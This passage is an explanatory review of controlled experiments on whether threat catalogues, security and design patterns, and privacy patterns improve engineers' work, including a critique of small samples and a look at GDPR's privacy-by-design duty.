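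2 / 126 ≈ 0.016.

The reported values are almost at this limit. For both threats and controls, nobody without a catalogue got a higher average grade than anybody with one, and only ties prevented a perfect split. A test on groups this small can detect only a nearly perfect split, so it would have missed a moderate benefit, and any benefit it does detect will probably look larger than it is. The researchers also compared these two groups on six measures, and a strict correction for six tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, which no result from nine people could have met.

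The two groups also differed in work experience. According to the individual records in the thesis, the five people without a catalogue had worked for 14 years on average, compared with four or five years for the four people who had one. All four participants with ten or more years of experience were in the group without a catalogue. The experiment therefore understates the benefit of a catalogue if experience helps, but overstates it if senior staff are out of practice at detailed analysis.

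A more basic problem is that it is unclear who counted as an expert. The published averages for the four "security experts with a catalogue" match only one set of four participants, and the thesis labels two of them as having no security knowledge. It also labels one of the five experts without a catalogue as having none, and one of the six non-experts as having some. These labels may be wrong, since they give seven people security knowledge, while the text of the thesis puts the figure at 60% of the 15 participants, which is nine. The result depends on which version is right. Under the printed labels, the comparison is between three experts with a catalogue and four without. The group with a catalogue still does better, but an exact test gives p-values of about 0.14 for threats and 0.29 for controls.

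"Expert" also overstates these participants' experience. Only three of the 15 reported any experience of security risk assessment, and none of them had more than two years. They were air-traffic professionals who said they knew something about security or privacy, and had far less practice than the analysts in the interviews. The finding that experts benefit from a catalogue may not hold for people who do such analyses every month.

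Grouping the records by catalogue instead avoids the question of who was an expert. The five professionals with the air-traffic catalogue averaged 3.6 for threats and 3.3 for controls. The five with the general catalogue averaged 2.7 for both, slightly below the 2.8 of those with no catalogue. This is what one would expect if 155 relevant pages help a professional and 2,500 general ones do not, but with five people in each group the difference could easily be luck. A user of the air-traffic catalogue got the highest grade for threats. One grader explained that this was the only analysis with a threat relating to air traffic itself, the loss of safe separation between aircraft. The four other participants with that catalogue listed no such threat.

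### Whether a catalogue can replace an expert

Managers would most like to know whether a catalogue lets people without security training match security experts. In this experiment, the six non-experts with a catalogue averaged 2.5 and the five experts without one averaged 2.8. The difference was not significant (p = 0.50 for threats and 0.40 for controls), but the equivalence test did not establish equivalence either (p = 0.15 and 0.12). The data are compatible with equal performance and with a gap of more than 0.7 of a grade, so Labunets and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

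*The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015), an earlier publication, makes a stronger claim. Its abstract states that non-experts with catalogues identified threats and controls of the same quality as security experts without them. The two papers almost certainly report on the same 15 people, so counting them as one study in favour and one undecided would probably count the same evidence twice. Labunets lists the 2015 paper as a partial publication of the thesis chapter that describes these experiments, and the chapter has only one group of professionals.

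The conclusions differ because the researchers interpreted similar results differently. The 2015 abstract probably treats the absence of a significant difference as equality. The 2023 paper requires positive evidence of equality and does not find it. The thesis reports the failed equivalence tests, but its advice to managers is that non-experts with catalogues can produce work comparable to that of security experts. The cautious reading, that equality has not been shown, is right because a comparison of six people with five will miss most differences that matter.

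Even proof that the non-experts matched the experts would have been a modest success for catalogues, since the experts' average of 2.8 is below "fair". The experiment also lacks the most informative group, non-experts without a catalogue. The six non-experts might have scored 1.5 without one, or they might still have scored 2.5. People with no background in threat analysis can identify some threats correctly. Labunets and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 70 to 80% of the threats listed by security novices were correct, compared with nearly all of those listed by experts.

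A catalogue may also make a method harder to use. The 2015 abstract reports that participants found the method easier to use without a catalogue, although only at a 10% significance level. In the 2023 paper, experts without a catalogue rated the method 3.6 for ease of finding controls, and non-experts with one rated it 3.0 (p = 0.07).

### Looking things up and checking for omissions

After the experiments, the participants discussed what they had used the catalogues for, and their comments fit the theory from the interviews. Novices looked things up in the catalogue. One called it really helpful for people with no background, and another described it as a good starting point. Participants with security knowledge started from their own ideas. One of them recommended relying on experience first and then using the catalogue to cover generic points the analyst might have forgotten. This group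 also complained that the suggestions were not specific enough to the remote tower.

All of this comes from what people said about their own behaviour. The researchers did not record which pages anyone opened, or when. The nearest thing to an observation comes from a participant without a catalogue who sat near users of the general one, and who said those users were "lost in the pages" and always came up with the same two or three items.

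A larger catalogue suits people checking for omissions, who want a complete list and can skip familiar entries quickly, but it slows down people looking for an answer, who have to understand each entry before rejecting it. Novices found the general catalogue hard to navigate, and one participant said it was difficult for non-technical people to consult. One user of the air-traffic catalogue read only the titles and could write a sufficient analysis from them. That is possible with 32 threats, but reading 621 titles would be a lot of work.

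Links between threats and controls matter most to novices. The air-traffic catalogue lists the controls for each threat, and one participant said that once the threat was clear, finding the controls was "really a mechanical task". A participant who used the general catalogue complained that it had no direct links and that participants had to match controls to threats themselves. It does have such links, but they are in a separate section and that participant evidently missed them.

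Users also stop judging when a step is mechanical. The thesis notes that participants without security knowledge could not assess the quality of the threats and controls they had found, and worried about navigation instead. Good links keep such users from matching the wrong control to a threat. But they will also copy catalogue advice that is outdated or does not suit the system, and it will look as well organised as the rest.

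Labunets and colleagues suggest a search tool that lists every applicable control for a category of threat. Domain experts could use it for a first analysis and have a security expert check the result. The catalogue could then be as long as security experts want, because novices would see only the relevant part. The researchers haven't tested the tool, and they say their results don't justify leaving out the security expert.

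### Letting software make the first choice

A tool can also suggest entries before the user searches. Riaz, King and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Identifying the Implied*, using templates for security requirements with gaps to fill in. Their software reads a description of what a system should do and picks out templates that may apply. For example, "a nurse can update a patient's record" implies that the system must check who is a nurse and log changes, although it mentions neither.

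The researchers ran the first experiment in a graduate security class at North Carolina State University in 2014, where one group had the automatic suggestions and a control group did not. They repeated it at the University of Trento, at North Carolina State again and at the University of Costa Rica, with 205 participants in all. On average, participants with the suggestions identified 84% more of the requirements on the researchers' reference list. In two of the three replications, they covered significantly more of the list than the control group and worked significantly more efficiently. About 80% of those who had the templates favoured using them.

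These trials are stronger evidence than the air-traffic experiments that written-down expertise helps beginners, because they have a control group without help and about six times as many participants. They measure recall, the share of the reference list that a participant finds, and a large relative gain can still leave most of the list unfound. For example, a hypothetical student who finds 18 of 100 requirements instead of 10 has improved by 80% but still missed 82.

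In *DIGS*, Riaz, Stallings and colleagues (2016) tested patterns for security goals with 28 participants, who worked on a mobile banking system and a personnel system. Participants with the patterns identified more of the goals that the system descriptions only implied, and they felt more confident, but overall recall was low. Labunets and colleagues describe this work as successful to varying degrees, depending on the type of requirement.

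Automatic suggestions replace the search, but users still have to decide which ones are relevant. Participants in the 2017 trials seemed able to tell relevant templates from irrelevant ones, and Riaz and colleagues thought more support would have made participants more willing to fill in the templates.

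## Whether designers given patterns produce better designs

Researchers have run experiments since 1997 on whether patterns improve engineers' designs, mostly using the Gang of Four's ordinary design patterns. Those patterns aim to make programs easier to change, which doesn't necessarily make them secure. But researchers have repeated these experiments more often than any on security patterns, and they test the same claim, that a written solution improves the work of people who did not invent it.

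### Changing programs built with patterns

Prechelt, Unger and colleagues (2001), in *A Controlled Experiment in Maintenance*, studied 29 professional software engineers from a Munich company, nearly half of whom knew nothing about patterns. The researchers wrote two versions of each of four small programs, one using Gang of Four patterns and the other a simpler structure that could do only what was needed at the time. The engineers changed two programs on paper, took a patterns course that ran into the next day, and then changed the other two. Each engineer worked on two programs with patterns and two without.

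Each program tested a different pattern. Observer lets parts of a program subscribe to updates from another part. Visitor keeps an operation on many kinds of object in one place, separate from the objects. Decorator wraps an object in layers that each add a function, and Abstract Factory creates sets of matching objects. The table gives average times in minutes for the main tasks.

| Pattern | Change to make | With the pattern | Simpler version |
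|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Show a second display, before the course | 46.6 | 18.5 |
| Observer | Show a second display, after the course | 20.0 | 16.2 |
| Observer | Let users add displays while the program runs | 15.3 | 21.4 |
| Visitor | Add a new operation, before the course | 47.1 | 52.2 |
| Visitor | Add a new operation, after the course | 42.4 | 29.5 |
| Decorator | Add error correction to a communication channel | 28.8 | 46.2 |
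| Decorator | Create a channel with compression and encryption | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| Abstract Factory | Support a new output device | 37.5 | 32.0 |

Engineers without training took two and a half times as long with Observer, and a day's teaching removed most of that extra time. Observer saved time when the task was to add exactly the flexibility it provides, which the researchers admitted was an unfair comparison. The differences for Abstract Factory, and for Visitor before the course, were small enough to be due to chance.

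Decorator had the clearest effects, making it easier to extend a channel but harder to switch on encryption correctly. Of the 15 engineers who added error correction to the simpler program, 13 made mistakes, while none of the 14 with the pattern did. But when the engineers had to create a channel that compressed and encrypted its data, nobody with the simpler program got it wrong, while six of the 14 with the pattern did, because the pattern leaves the user to nest the layers in the right order. The researchers point out that a small helper function would solve this, though engineers would have to think to write it.

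Prechelt and colleagues advised engineers to use the pattern when in doubt, since unexpected requirements often turn up later. The advice is reasonable, but their experiment did not test it because they had deliberately left out later requirements.

Vokáč, Tichy and colleagues (2004) repeated the experiment in *A Controlled Experiment Comparing the Maintainability of Programs* and got some different results. They used the same programs, with minor errors fixed, and the same teacher, but paid 44 people, 39 of them professionals from 11 companies, to write and test real code on computers instead of paper. Observer helped and Visitor did serious harm, whereas the original experiment had found Observer harmful and Visitor roughly neutral. The results for Decorator and Abstract Factory were much the same as before. Only six participants had practical experience of the patterns in the programs,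 yet many understood Observer and, to some extent, Decorator intuitively.

Krein, Prechelt and colleagues (2016), in *A Multi-Site Joint Replication of a Design Patterns Experiment Using Moderator Variables*, called the combined findings of pattern studies "highly inconsistent" and looked for conditions that might explain the differences. According to the research blog It Will Never Work in Theory (2016), their conclusions cover 126 participants from five universities and 12 software companies. Decorator worked better than the simpler design if the developer had at least some prior knowledge of the pattern. Abstract Factory worked about as well as the simpler design, and developers needed more knowledge or experience to benefit from it.

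Prior knowledge is a plausible explanation, but it conflicts with the original result, in which Decorator helped equally before and after the course. It would also weaken the claim that patterns help non-experts, who by definition start with the least knowledge.

### Comments that name the patterns

In *Two Controlled Experiments Assessing the Usefulness of Design Pattern Information*, Prechelt, Unger and colleagues (1997) tested whether it helps to point out the patterns in a program, which the next programmer may not notice. They gave 74 students in Karlsruhe and 22 in St. Louis two short programs that already used patterns. Each student got one program with 10 to 22 extra lines of comments naming the patterns and the other without them. Both programs already had thorough comments, so the extra lines were a small addition.

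In Karlsruhe, 15 of 38 students with the extra comments fully solved the main task on one program, compared with 7 of 36 without them. On the other program, the two groups were equally accurate, but the students with the comments were faster, at 51.5 minutes against 57.9. The students in St. Louis finished the first program in 52.1 minutes with the comments and 67.5 without. Their results on the other program were meaningless because only two of 13 solved it.

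These differences all point the same way, but the statistics are weak. The researchers used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Under the more usual two-sided test, the p-values for the time savings would roughly double, from 0.046 and 0.055 to about 0.09 and 0.11, both above the 0.05 threshold. Still, ten lines of comments take almost no effort to write, so they are worth adding even if the benefit is uncertain.

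The comments helped because the students had just studied patterns and could read the names as a summary of the design. An experiment on pairs of designers suggests a similar benefit in conversation. Riaz, Williams and colleagues (2012), in *On the Design of Empirical Studies to Evaluate Software Patterns*, report that before a three-month patterns course, one partner dominated the discussion and hardly anybody explained the design. After the course, pairs started with a clear explanation and contributed more equally. The gain comes from a shared vocabulary, so an engineer who reads a catalogue alone would not get it.

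### Which benefits held up

Zhang and Budgen (2012), in *What Do We Know about the Effectiveness of Software Design Patterns?*, searched the literature up to the end of 2009 for studies of the 23 Gang of Four patterns. They found 611 candidate papers, ten of which described a total of 11 experiments, and added seven less rigorous experience reports. They could not find firm support for any of the general claims made for patterns. They did find some support for patterns as a framework for maintenance, and some qualitative evidence that patterns do not help novices learn about design.

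The evidence also covers few patterns. In a later article, *Design Patterns: Magic or Myth?*, Budgen explains that only Composite, Observer and Visitor appeared in more than half of the experiments. Budgen was also more sceptical about maintenance in this article, and said that the experiments gave little, if any, support for the benefits of patterns. Budgen concluded that using them well "requires much more than a catalog, however good it might be".

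Zhang and Budgen also surveyed people who had written about patterns and others interested in them, and got 206 usable replies. Respondents could name up to three patterns they found really useful and up to three of no value, which produced 389 positive votes and 113 negative ones. Observer and Composite ranked highest. Memento, which saves an earlier state of an object, got no positive votes. Even among enthusiasts, few people wanted several of the 23 patterns in this famous catalogue, and a beginner could not tell from its format which ones they were.

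Riaz and colleagues' 2012 survey describes a study in which novices struggled to identify the most suitable pattern, and a single worked example was often not enough to help them recognise the same pattern in a new problem. After choosing a pattern, they had most trouble mapping its general description onto their own design. They left out key classes or could not translate the pattern's generic operations into specific ones. In another study, students applied patterns successfully but found it hard to say why they had used them.

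Better teaching material can help designers use patterns. In a comparison of teams writing mobile applications, the team given several concrete examples for its own kind of problem used the patterns, while the team given only basic descriptions did not. But if the examples are very close to the task, participants can copy them, so the researcher learns little about whether they could use the pattern elsewhere.

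Riaz, Breaux and Williams (2015), in *How have we evaluated software pattern application?*, extended the count to 30 studies with human participants, six of them replications. Sixteen studies looked at maintenance, and only four evaluated patterns for a system's overall architecture. The studies used 31 different measures, which makes their results hard to combine. The most common measure, used in 15 studies, was time to complete a task. Time can mislead, because people who misunderstand a task often finish early. In the Karlsruhe experiment, students without the extra comments were faster on one program mainly because many of them produced wrong answers quickly.

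Together, the studies support two modest benefits. Patterns help people who already know them to communicate about a design, and they make some programs easier to maintain. There is no good evidence that reading a catalogue turns a novice into a better designer, or that patterns improve quality or productivity in general.

### Thirty-two teams design a bank

*Do security patterns really help designers?* (Yskout, Scandariato and Joosen, 2015) reports the most direct test of whether security patterns help people with little security expertise produce more secure designs or work faster. In the experiment, 32 teams of master's students on a software architecture course designed a banking system of realistic size, some with patterns and some without. The researchers detected no difference between the two groups in security or productivity, though the teams preferred to work with patterns.

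The teams without patterns were taking the same course, and most master's students in computing have met passwords, access rights and encrypted connections. The experiment therefore measured what patterns add to an ordinary technical education, which is the right comparison for most companies. If the teams without patterns already knew the common controls, the patterns could help only a little.

How graders score security also affects how much patterns can improve the scores. If graders award points for each standard control, scores will bunch together because nearly every bank design will have a login and encryption. If they instead count how many attacks the design would stop, small mistakes matter, such as a transfer function that never checks who is requesting the transfer. A catalogue that explains those details would have a better chance of showing an effect.

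The more serious limit is the number of teams. An experiment can miss a real effect because scores vary so much between teams that the effect disappears in the noise. Statisticians express this as power, the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. By convention, researchers aim for 80%. If the researchers split the 32 teams equally, the smallest difference that they had an 80% chance of detecting was about

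(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 0.99

standard deviations. The standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold of p = 0.05 and the 0.84 from the 80% target, and each 16 is the number of teams in a group. The exact split matters little, since groups of 12 and 20 would give 1.02.

A difference of one standard deviation is large. If designs without patterns averaged 50 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 15, patterns would have had to raise the average to 65 for the experiment to be likely to detect the difference. The typical team with patterns would then have scored higher than about 84% of the teams without them, and few teaching materials have that much effect.

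A gain half that size would still be worth having, because it would lift the typical team above about 69% of teams without patterns. An experiment with 32 teams would detect it less than 30% of the time. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 126 teams, split evenly between the two groups. Even if the two groups had scored the same on average, the data would have been compatible with anything from a loss of 0.7 standard deviations to a gain of 0.7.

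The experiment counts against the strongest claim for security patterns, that they make novices perform more like experts. The gap between novices and experts in security design is probably wide, so patterns that closed most of it should have produced a detectable difference. The experiment does not rule out a moderate benefit or moderate harm.

### Preference without measured improvement

The teams' preference for patterns resembles the students' liking for the air-traffic catalogue, which did not show in their grades either. People might like patterns that do not improve their designs because a pattern gives them somewhere to start and a name for what they are doing, so they may feel less lost. They can also justify a decision by citing a recognised source. And students who know that their lecturers are studying security patterns may guess which answer would please them.

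Such a preference has some practical value because engineers are more likely to keep using a method they like, and a liked method that does no harm is easier to improve than one that everybody avoids. But a team that believes its patterns have taken care of security may cut short its review, and its product could then be less secure than one built by a more cautious team without a catalogue. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

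Two of the three researchers later suggested why the patterns might not have helped. Van den Berghe, Yskout and Joosen (2018), in *Security Patterns 2.0*, argue that most security patterns show how to package a security feature so that it is easy to maintain, but say little about the design mistakes that let attackers in. One of the two login patterns they examined, Authenticator, tells the designer to verify a user's identity and then issue a proof of it, but doesn't specify how to store the information for checking passwords, how to attach the proof to the user or when to check it again. A designer can find some of the answers in related patterns, but has to combine them correctly.

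The Security Session pattern has a similar gap. It recommends giving each logged-in user a session identifier, which the browser sends with every request. Anyone who obtains or guesses the identifier can act as that user. The pattern mentions that identifiers should be hard to guess but doesn't explain how to achieve this, and it barely mentions that they must stay secret. Van den Berghe and colleagues also complain that security patterns do not specify which attackers they protect against. A login, for instance, does little against a dishonest employee who already has an account.

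As a remedy, they propose a modelling language with built-in symbols for attackers, sensitive data and the points where a system enforces a rule. To draw a session in this language, the author has to show that the system must protect two stores of data, one for passwords and one for sessions, and check users in two places. They are advocating their own language, and they support it with two examples rather than an experiment. But their diagnosis fits the banking result, since students who know that a bank needs a login learn little from a pattern whose advice is to add one.

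### Experiments in which patterns did better

The pattern group did better in two other security experiments. Those experiments' comparison groups differed from the banking study's, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

| Experiment | Group with patterns | Comparison group | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yskout and colleagues | Security patterns | No patterns | No difference detected |
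| Abramov and colleagues | Patterns within a complete method, with checks and automatic generation of the database structure | Access rules written directly in database languages | Better rules in less time with patterns |
| Pedraza-García and colleagues | Patterns plus a way of analysing misuse | Tactics plus a different method | 3.0 with patterns, 1.9 with tactics, on a scale from 1 to 5 |

*Evaluation of the Pattern-based method for Secure Development (PbSD)* (Abramov et al., 2012) tested a method for designing databases that follow an organisation's rules on who may see what data. The comparison group wrote the rules directly in SQL, the standard database language, and Oracle's VPD, which restricts the rows each user can see. Participants using the pattern-based method specified access rights more accurately for tables, columns and rows. They also finished sooner and found their method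 clearer and easier to use.

In this study, participants preferred the pattern-based method and also performed better with it. But the comparison group lacked much more than patterns. The pattern-based method guides the designer, checks that the design follows the organisation's rules and generates the database structure from it. A designer who writes rules by hand has none of this help, and row-level rules are easy to get wrong. The result therefore supports the method as a whole, and the patterns themselves may have contributed little. The researchers had also developed the method themselves. They suggested that patterns in general might have similar benefits, but said this needed further study.

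Pedraza-García, Noël and colleagues (2016), in *Mitigating Security Threats Using Tactics and Patterns*, asked 40 undergraduates to analyse and modify the design of a simple tsunami warning system. Some students used patterns with misuse activities, a technique for finding ways an attacker could abuse each step of the system's work. The others used architectural tactics, which are brief design strategies, such as limiting access or detecting intruders, without the structure a pattern gives for achieving them. The students with patterns did significantly better at countering threats, although their average score of 3.0 was only the middle of the scale.

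The comparison group had tactics but no detailed solutions, and it also used a different procedure for analysing threats, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. It also had no group with neither patterns nor tactics, so patterns may have helped, tactics may have confused people, or both. One of the researchers, Eduardo Fernandez, had written a catalogue of security patterns, which gave the team a stake in the outcome.

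Pedraza-García and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments with professionals favoured high-level concepts over detailed advice. They think that novices benefit more from the detailed advice. This is plausible, since a professional can fill in the details behind "limit access" and may find a long write-up distracting. If so, researchers cannot assume that results from students apply to working engineers, or the reverse.

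Like the tsunami study, some experiments on other kinds of pattern found that more explicit help produced better results. Riaz and colleagues describe a usability study in which designers given only the task description considered a third as many of the system's relevant duties as designers given a full pattern. But the pattern listed those duties, so the score partly measured whether people could work through a list.

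*The use of pattern participants relationships for integrating patterns* (Kamal, Avgeriou and Zdun, 2013) examines how to combine several architectural patterns in one system. Existing pattern languages show that two patterns belong together but not how their parts connect. Kamal and colleagues described those connections, and in a controlled experiment this helped inexperienced designers combine the patterns.

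### How far the results reach

Most participants in these experiments were students, and the tasks were small. The programs in the Munich study had fewer than 700 lines each, and 15 of the 19 studies in Riaz and colleagues' 2012 survey had fewer than 50 participants. Volunteers also drop out, and the ones who stay are probably keener than average. In one study, 84 students signed up and 10 finished.

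It is unclear whether studying students on short tasks overstates or understates the benefit of patterns. Students may have more to learn from a pattern than professionals do, but they are also less able to apply it. Short tasks probably understate the benefit of ordinary design patterns, whose advocates promise savings over years of changes. They may overstate the benefit of security patterns, because participants know that security matters, whereas engineers in a company also have deadlines and customers who want new features.

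The security experiments also judged designs or specifications, and nobody attacked a finished system to see whether the patterns had made it harder to break into. Even if a design includes every appropriate control, the finished product can fail because a programmer leaves a password in the code or an administrator turns a check off. Shostack, Smith and colleagues, who reported on a research seminar about secure development in 2019, found little data on how design principles and methods affect the systems that developers build. They wrote that this makes it hard for companies to choose practices that reduce vulnerabilities at a reasonable cost.

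Newer work has studied code more directly but has not filled the gap. Cunha and Pombo (2023), in *Automated Reusable Tests for Mitigating Secure Pattern Interpretation Errors*, asked 70 junior programmers with bachelor's degrees to program three security patterns. In one task, a component called a Secure Factory had to return a user's full record to that user and only the public part to anyone else. About two-thirds of the programmers could explain the pattern after programming it. Nearly all of the programs returned the right data, but many did not follow the pattern's prescribed structure.

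Cunha and Pombo regard the structural errors as a security risk, but their results suggest the risk was small in this case, because the access rule worked even where the structure was wrong. This finding supports the complaint by van den Berghe and colleagues that some security patterns are mostly about tidy construction. A faulty structure could still cause trouble later, when somebody changes the program.

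The researchers then gave the same programmers a set of automatic tests. The programmers labelled the parts of their code that played each role in the pattern, and the tests checked that the parts existed and fitted together. None of the new versions had structural errors. Some improvement was to be expected, since the tests check for exactly those errors and the programmers were attempting the tasks again. The study had no group working without patterns, so it shows how people misapply patterns but not whether patterns made the programs safer.

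There is even less evidence about professionals. No published experiment from 2020 to 2026 seems to have given security patterns to one group of working engineers, withheld them from another, and compared the security of what they built. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025) examined how 26 knowledgeable people in industry select and build features such as logins and encryption. It starts from the premise that researchers still lack hard data on what practitioners need. The study can help pattern authors choose better topics, but it did not test patterns.

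## Privacy patterns and the legal duty of privacy by design

Since May 2018, organisations that handle personal data in the European Union have had a legal duty to design data protection into their systems. Researchers had already begun collecting privacy patterns to help engineers do this. Privacy is therefore a good field for studying whether engineers use a catalogue once the law gives their employers a reason to.

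### A duty without a design

The duty comes from Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use people's data, must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to apply the law's principles, both when planning a system and while running it. One of these principles is data minimisation, which means using only as much personal data as the purpose requires. The system's default settings must follow the same rule. Article 25 gives pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes and keeping the key elsewhere) as an example of a suitable technique but doesn't require it.

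Article 25 of the GDPR is deliberately vague. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) that the article does not require any specific measure. Controllers must choose measures that work for their own use of data and be able to show that they do.

Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design but doesn't tell engineers what to build. *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default* (Michelakaki and Barros Vale, 2023), a report for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, cites the criticism that the article is vague and fits poorly with privacy engineers' methods. The report traces the idea of privacy by design to Ann Cavoukian, a Canadian privacy commissioner who proposed it in the 1990s. Cavoukian's seven principles, such as "Privacy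 as the Default Setting", don't tell engineers much about what to build either. The researchers behind Privacy Patterns, a free online catalogue, describe their aim as turning "lawyer speak into engineering speak".

### Eight strategies

In *Privacy Design Strategies*, Hoepman (2012) derived eight broad strategies from data protection law and older privacy principles. Engineers can use them before they have a design to improve. A few years later, in *Poster: A Critical Analysis of Privacy Design Strategies*, Colesky, Hoepman and Hillen matched more than a hundred published patterns to the strategies. The match was too coarse, so they added a level of tactics between the strategies and the patterns.

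The table combines two later accounts: Hoepman's booklet, also called *Privacy Design Strategies* (2022), and the Spanish data protection regulator's *A Guide to Privacy by Design* (2019). The last column applies each strategy to an imaginary phone app that warns users of rain.

| Strategy | What the designer does | Tactics | In the rain app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Uses as little personal data as possible | Select, exclude, strip, destroy | Ask for no name or email address |
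| Separate | Keeps data from different contexts apart | Isolate, distribute | Keep the user's history on the phone |
| Abstract | Uses data in less detail | Summarise, group, perturb | Work with the town, not the street corner |
| Hide | Protects data or cuts its link to a person | Restrict, obfuscate, dissociate, mix | Encrypt every request |
| Inform | Tells people what happens to their data | Supply, explain, notify | Explain why the app wants a location |
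| Control | Gives people a say over their data | Consent, alert, choose, update, retract | Let users type in a town instead |
| Enforce | Sets a privacy policy and makes sure staff follow it | Create, maintain, uphold | Forbid the sale of location records |
| Demonstrate | Keeps proof of all this | Record, audit, report | Write down why a town is precise enough |

"Control" here means a person's say over their own data, whereas in security it means a protective measure. Minimise, Separate, Abstract and Hide deal with the data itself, and the other strategies deal with the organisation's procedures. This affects who can carry them out. A programmer can usually encrypt a request without asking anybody, but needs a manager to ban the sale of location records.

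### Finding a pattern for a rough location

The designer of a rain-warning app first considers whether the app needs the user's location at all. It does, because rain is local, but it needs far less detail than a phone can provide, which is a position to within a few metres. Hoepman separates these two decisions. Minimise covers whether to use an item of data, and Abstract covers how much detail to use.

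The Abstract strategy has three tactics. Grouping people's data would not help a user who wants a forecast for one place. Perturbing the location would add a random error to it. Summarising the location, for instance by replacing the coordinates with the name of the town, keeps everything a forecast needs, so the designer chooses this tactic.

The matching entry in the catalogue is Privacy Patterns' *Location Granularity*, which applies to services that collect users' locations or pass them to another company. These services need some location data, but precise data exposes users to stalking and makes any leak more serious for the company. The solution is to collect only as much detail as the service needs, using existing geographic levels such as street, city and county. One example in the entry is a weather site that needs only a postcode. The drawback is that services that exchange locations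 must agree on the levels and need a more complex way to store them than a pair of coordinates.

So far a sensible programmer might have managed without help. The entry is most useful for its warning about the obvious shortcut, which is to cut digits off the coordinates. Two decimal places of latitude correspond to steps of about 1.1 kilometres, which sounds safely vague. But suppose the app sends its shortened position every ten seconds while the user walks north at 1.4 metres per second. The number stays the same for most of the walk. When it changes, the user has just crossed a known line on the map, and the company knows the latitude to within

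1.4 × 10 = 14 metres.

If the company can guess which street the user is on, it has the user's location. A change of town also reveals the user's location.

The entry also states that adding random errors "can be vulnerable to attack", but doesn't explain how. If the app adds a fresh error to every report, typically about a kilometre in each direction, an attacker can average a hundred reports from the user's home and reduce the error to about 1,000 / √100 = 100 metres. To prevent this, the designer would have to pick one error for each place and reuse it. A programmer without training in privacy is unlikely to work that out from this brief warning.

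Hoepman's booklet suggests rounding a location to a square kilometre for services such as restaurant searches, and doesn't mention the weakness at the boundaries. That weakness hardly matters for a single search, but it does for an app that runs all day. A designer who read only the strategy and not the pattern could therefore make the mistake that the pattern's contributors warn against.

The catalogue's labels can also make it harder to get from a tactic to the right pattern. Location Granularity is labelled with the strategy Abstract and the tactic Group, but replacing coordinates with a town fits Hoepman's tactic Summarise. A designer who searched by the correct tactic could therefore miss the pattern.

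The entry gives no number for how rough the location should be, so the designer must decide. A user is harder to identify in a town of 50,000 people than in a hamlet of 40, but a designer who followed only the pattern would send the name of the hamlet. In a similar example from the EDPB's guidelines, a transport company discovers that it could identify passengers from a single route if they live or work in thinly populated areas. Hoepman's booklet describes a test that would help, in which the reported location should fit at least some chosen number of people, so the area has to be larger where few people live.

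### Who writes and maintains the catalogue

Privacy Patterns contains 72 patterns. Its team page names 13 contributors, 12 from universities or public research institutes and one from a company. Funding came from two US government bodies, an EU research programme and a gift from Nokia. The team wants engineers, designers, lawyers and regulators to keep the catalogue up to date. It accepts contributions through GitHub, a code-sharing website that most experts on privacy law would find unfamiliar.

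The catalogue gives more help with informing users about their data than with deleting it. Judging by their one-line summaries, around 30 of the 72 patterns are mainly ways of telling users something, through notices, dashboards, labels or warnings. Three entries recommend icons for privacy policies. No summary describes how a company should delete its own stored records after a set time, although Hoepman has two tactics for removing data, Strip and Destroy.

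Some of the content is old. Two of the three examples in Location Granularity are Fire Eagle, a Yahoo service that closed years ago, and Geode, an experimental Firefox feature. The entry doesn't mention that today's phones let users share only an approximate location, which may be all the rain app needs. Article 25 requires controllers to take account of the state of the art, and the EDPB warns that a measure that was once good enough may stop being so, so a company that copied an outdated entry could not expect the catalogue to excuse it.

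Other collections include a pattern language for privacy-enhancing technologies, which Munawar Hafiz published in 2013, and the hundred or more patterns that Colesky and colleagues gathered. Reviews that count every privacy pattern in the research literature find several hundred, many of them duplicates. The conference paper *Land of the Lost* argues that researchers have concentrated on compiling and structuring catalogues and have given developers little help in choosing from them. The mislabelled location pattern is a small example of this problem.

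Nobody appears to have measured how many organisations or developers use privacy patterns. For security patterns there is at least a rough indication from one survey, in which about 15% of firms had a board to approve patterns. Privacy researchers have instead studied what developers do when asked to address privacy.

### Thirty-six developers design a health service

Senarath and Arachchilage (2018), in *Why developers cannot embed privacy into software systems?*, emailed 6,000 active GitHub programmers and offered a $15 voucher to anyone who would design an application. Of the 118 who replied, 37 took part, and the researchers discarded one poor entry. Because fewer than 1% of the programmers emailed took part, those who did were probably more interested in privacy, or had more free time, than the average programmer.

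The task was to design an online service through which patients pay to consult doctors by text or video. Participants were told to treat privacy as a requirement, and they could consider earning income from advertising and from sharing data with insurers and hospitals. Each developer listed the data the service would collect, drew diagrams of the data flows and the database, and then answered questions about the work.

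Many designs lacked basic protection for medical conversations. Of the 36 designs, 22 used encryption, 20 anonymised some data, 18 deleted data after a set period and 11 used pseudonyms. Three-quarters of the developers said they had applied data minimisation, but almost half of those who claimed to have followed a privacy practice had trouble describing how. Ten said they had carried out a privacy impact assessment, an analysis of how a system could harm the people whose data it holds. Only two, both trained in the method, had done so successfully. As with the students who used the air-traffic catalogue, the developers' own reports were a poor guide to the quality of their work.

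Senarath and Arachchilage sorted the developers' difficulties into five problems, and some developers had more than one. The last column of the table is an assessment of what a good pattern could do about each problem.

| Problem | Developers, out of 36 | Could a pattern help? |
|---|---|---|
| Not sure whether they had done it properly | 14 | Yes, if it includes a way to test the result |
| Could not turn a principle into a technique | 12 | Yes, this is the purpose of a pattern |
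| Privacy conflicted with other requirements | 10 | Only where one design can satisfy both |
| Did not know the privacy practices | 7 | Yes, if they found the catalogue |
| Believed a safeguard was unnecessary | 6 | Hardly, because they would not look for one |

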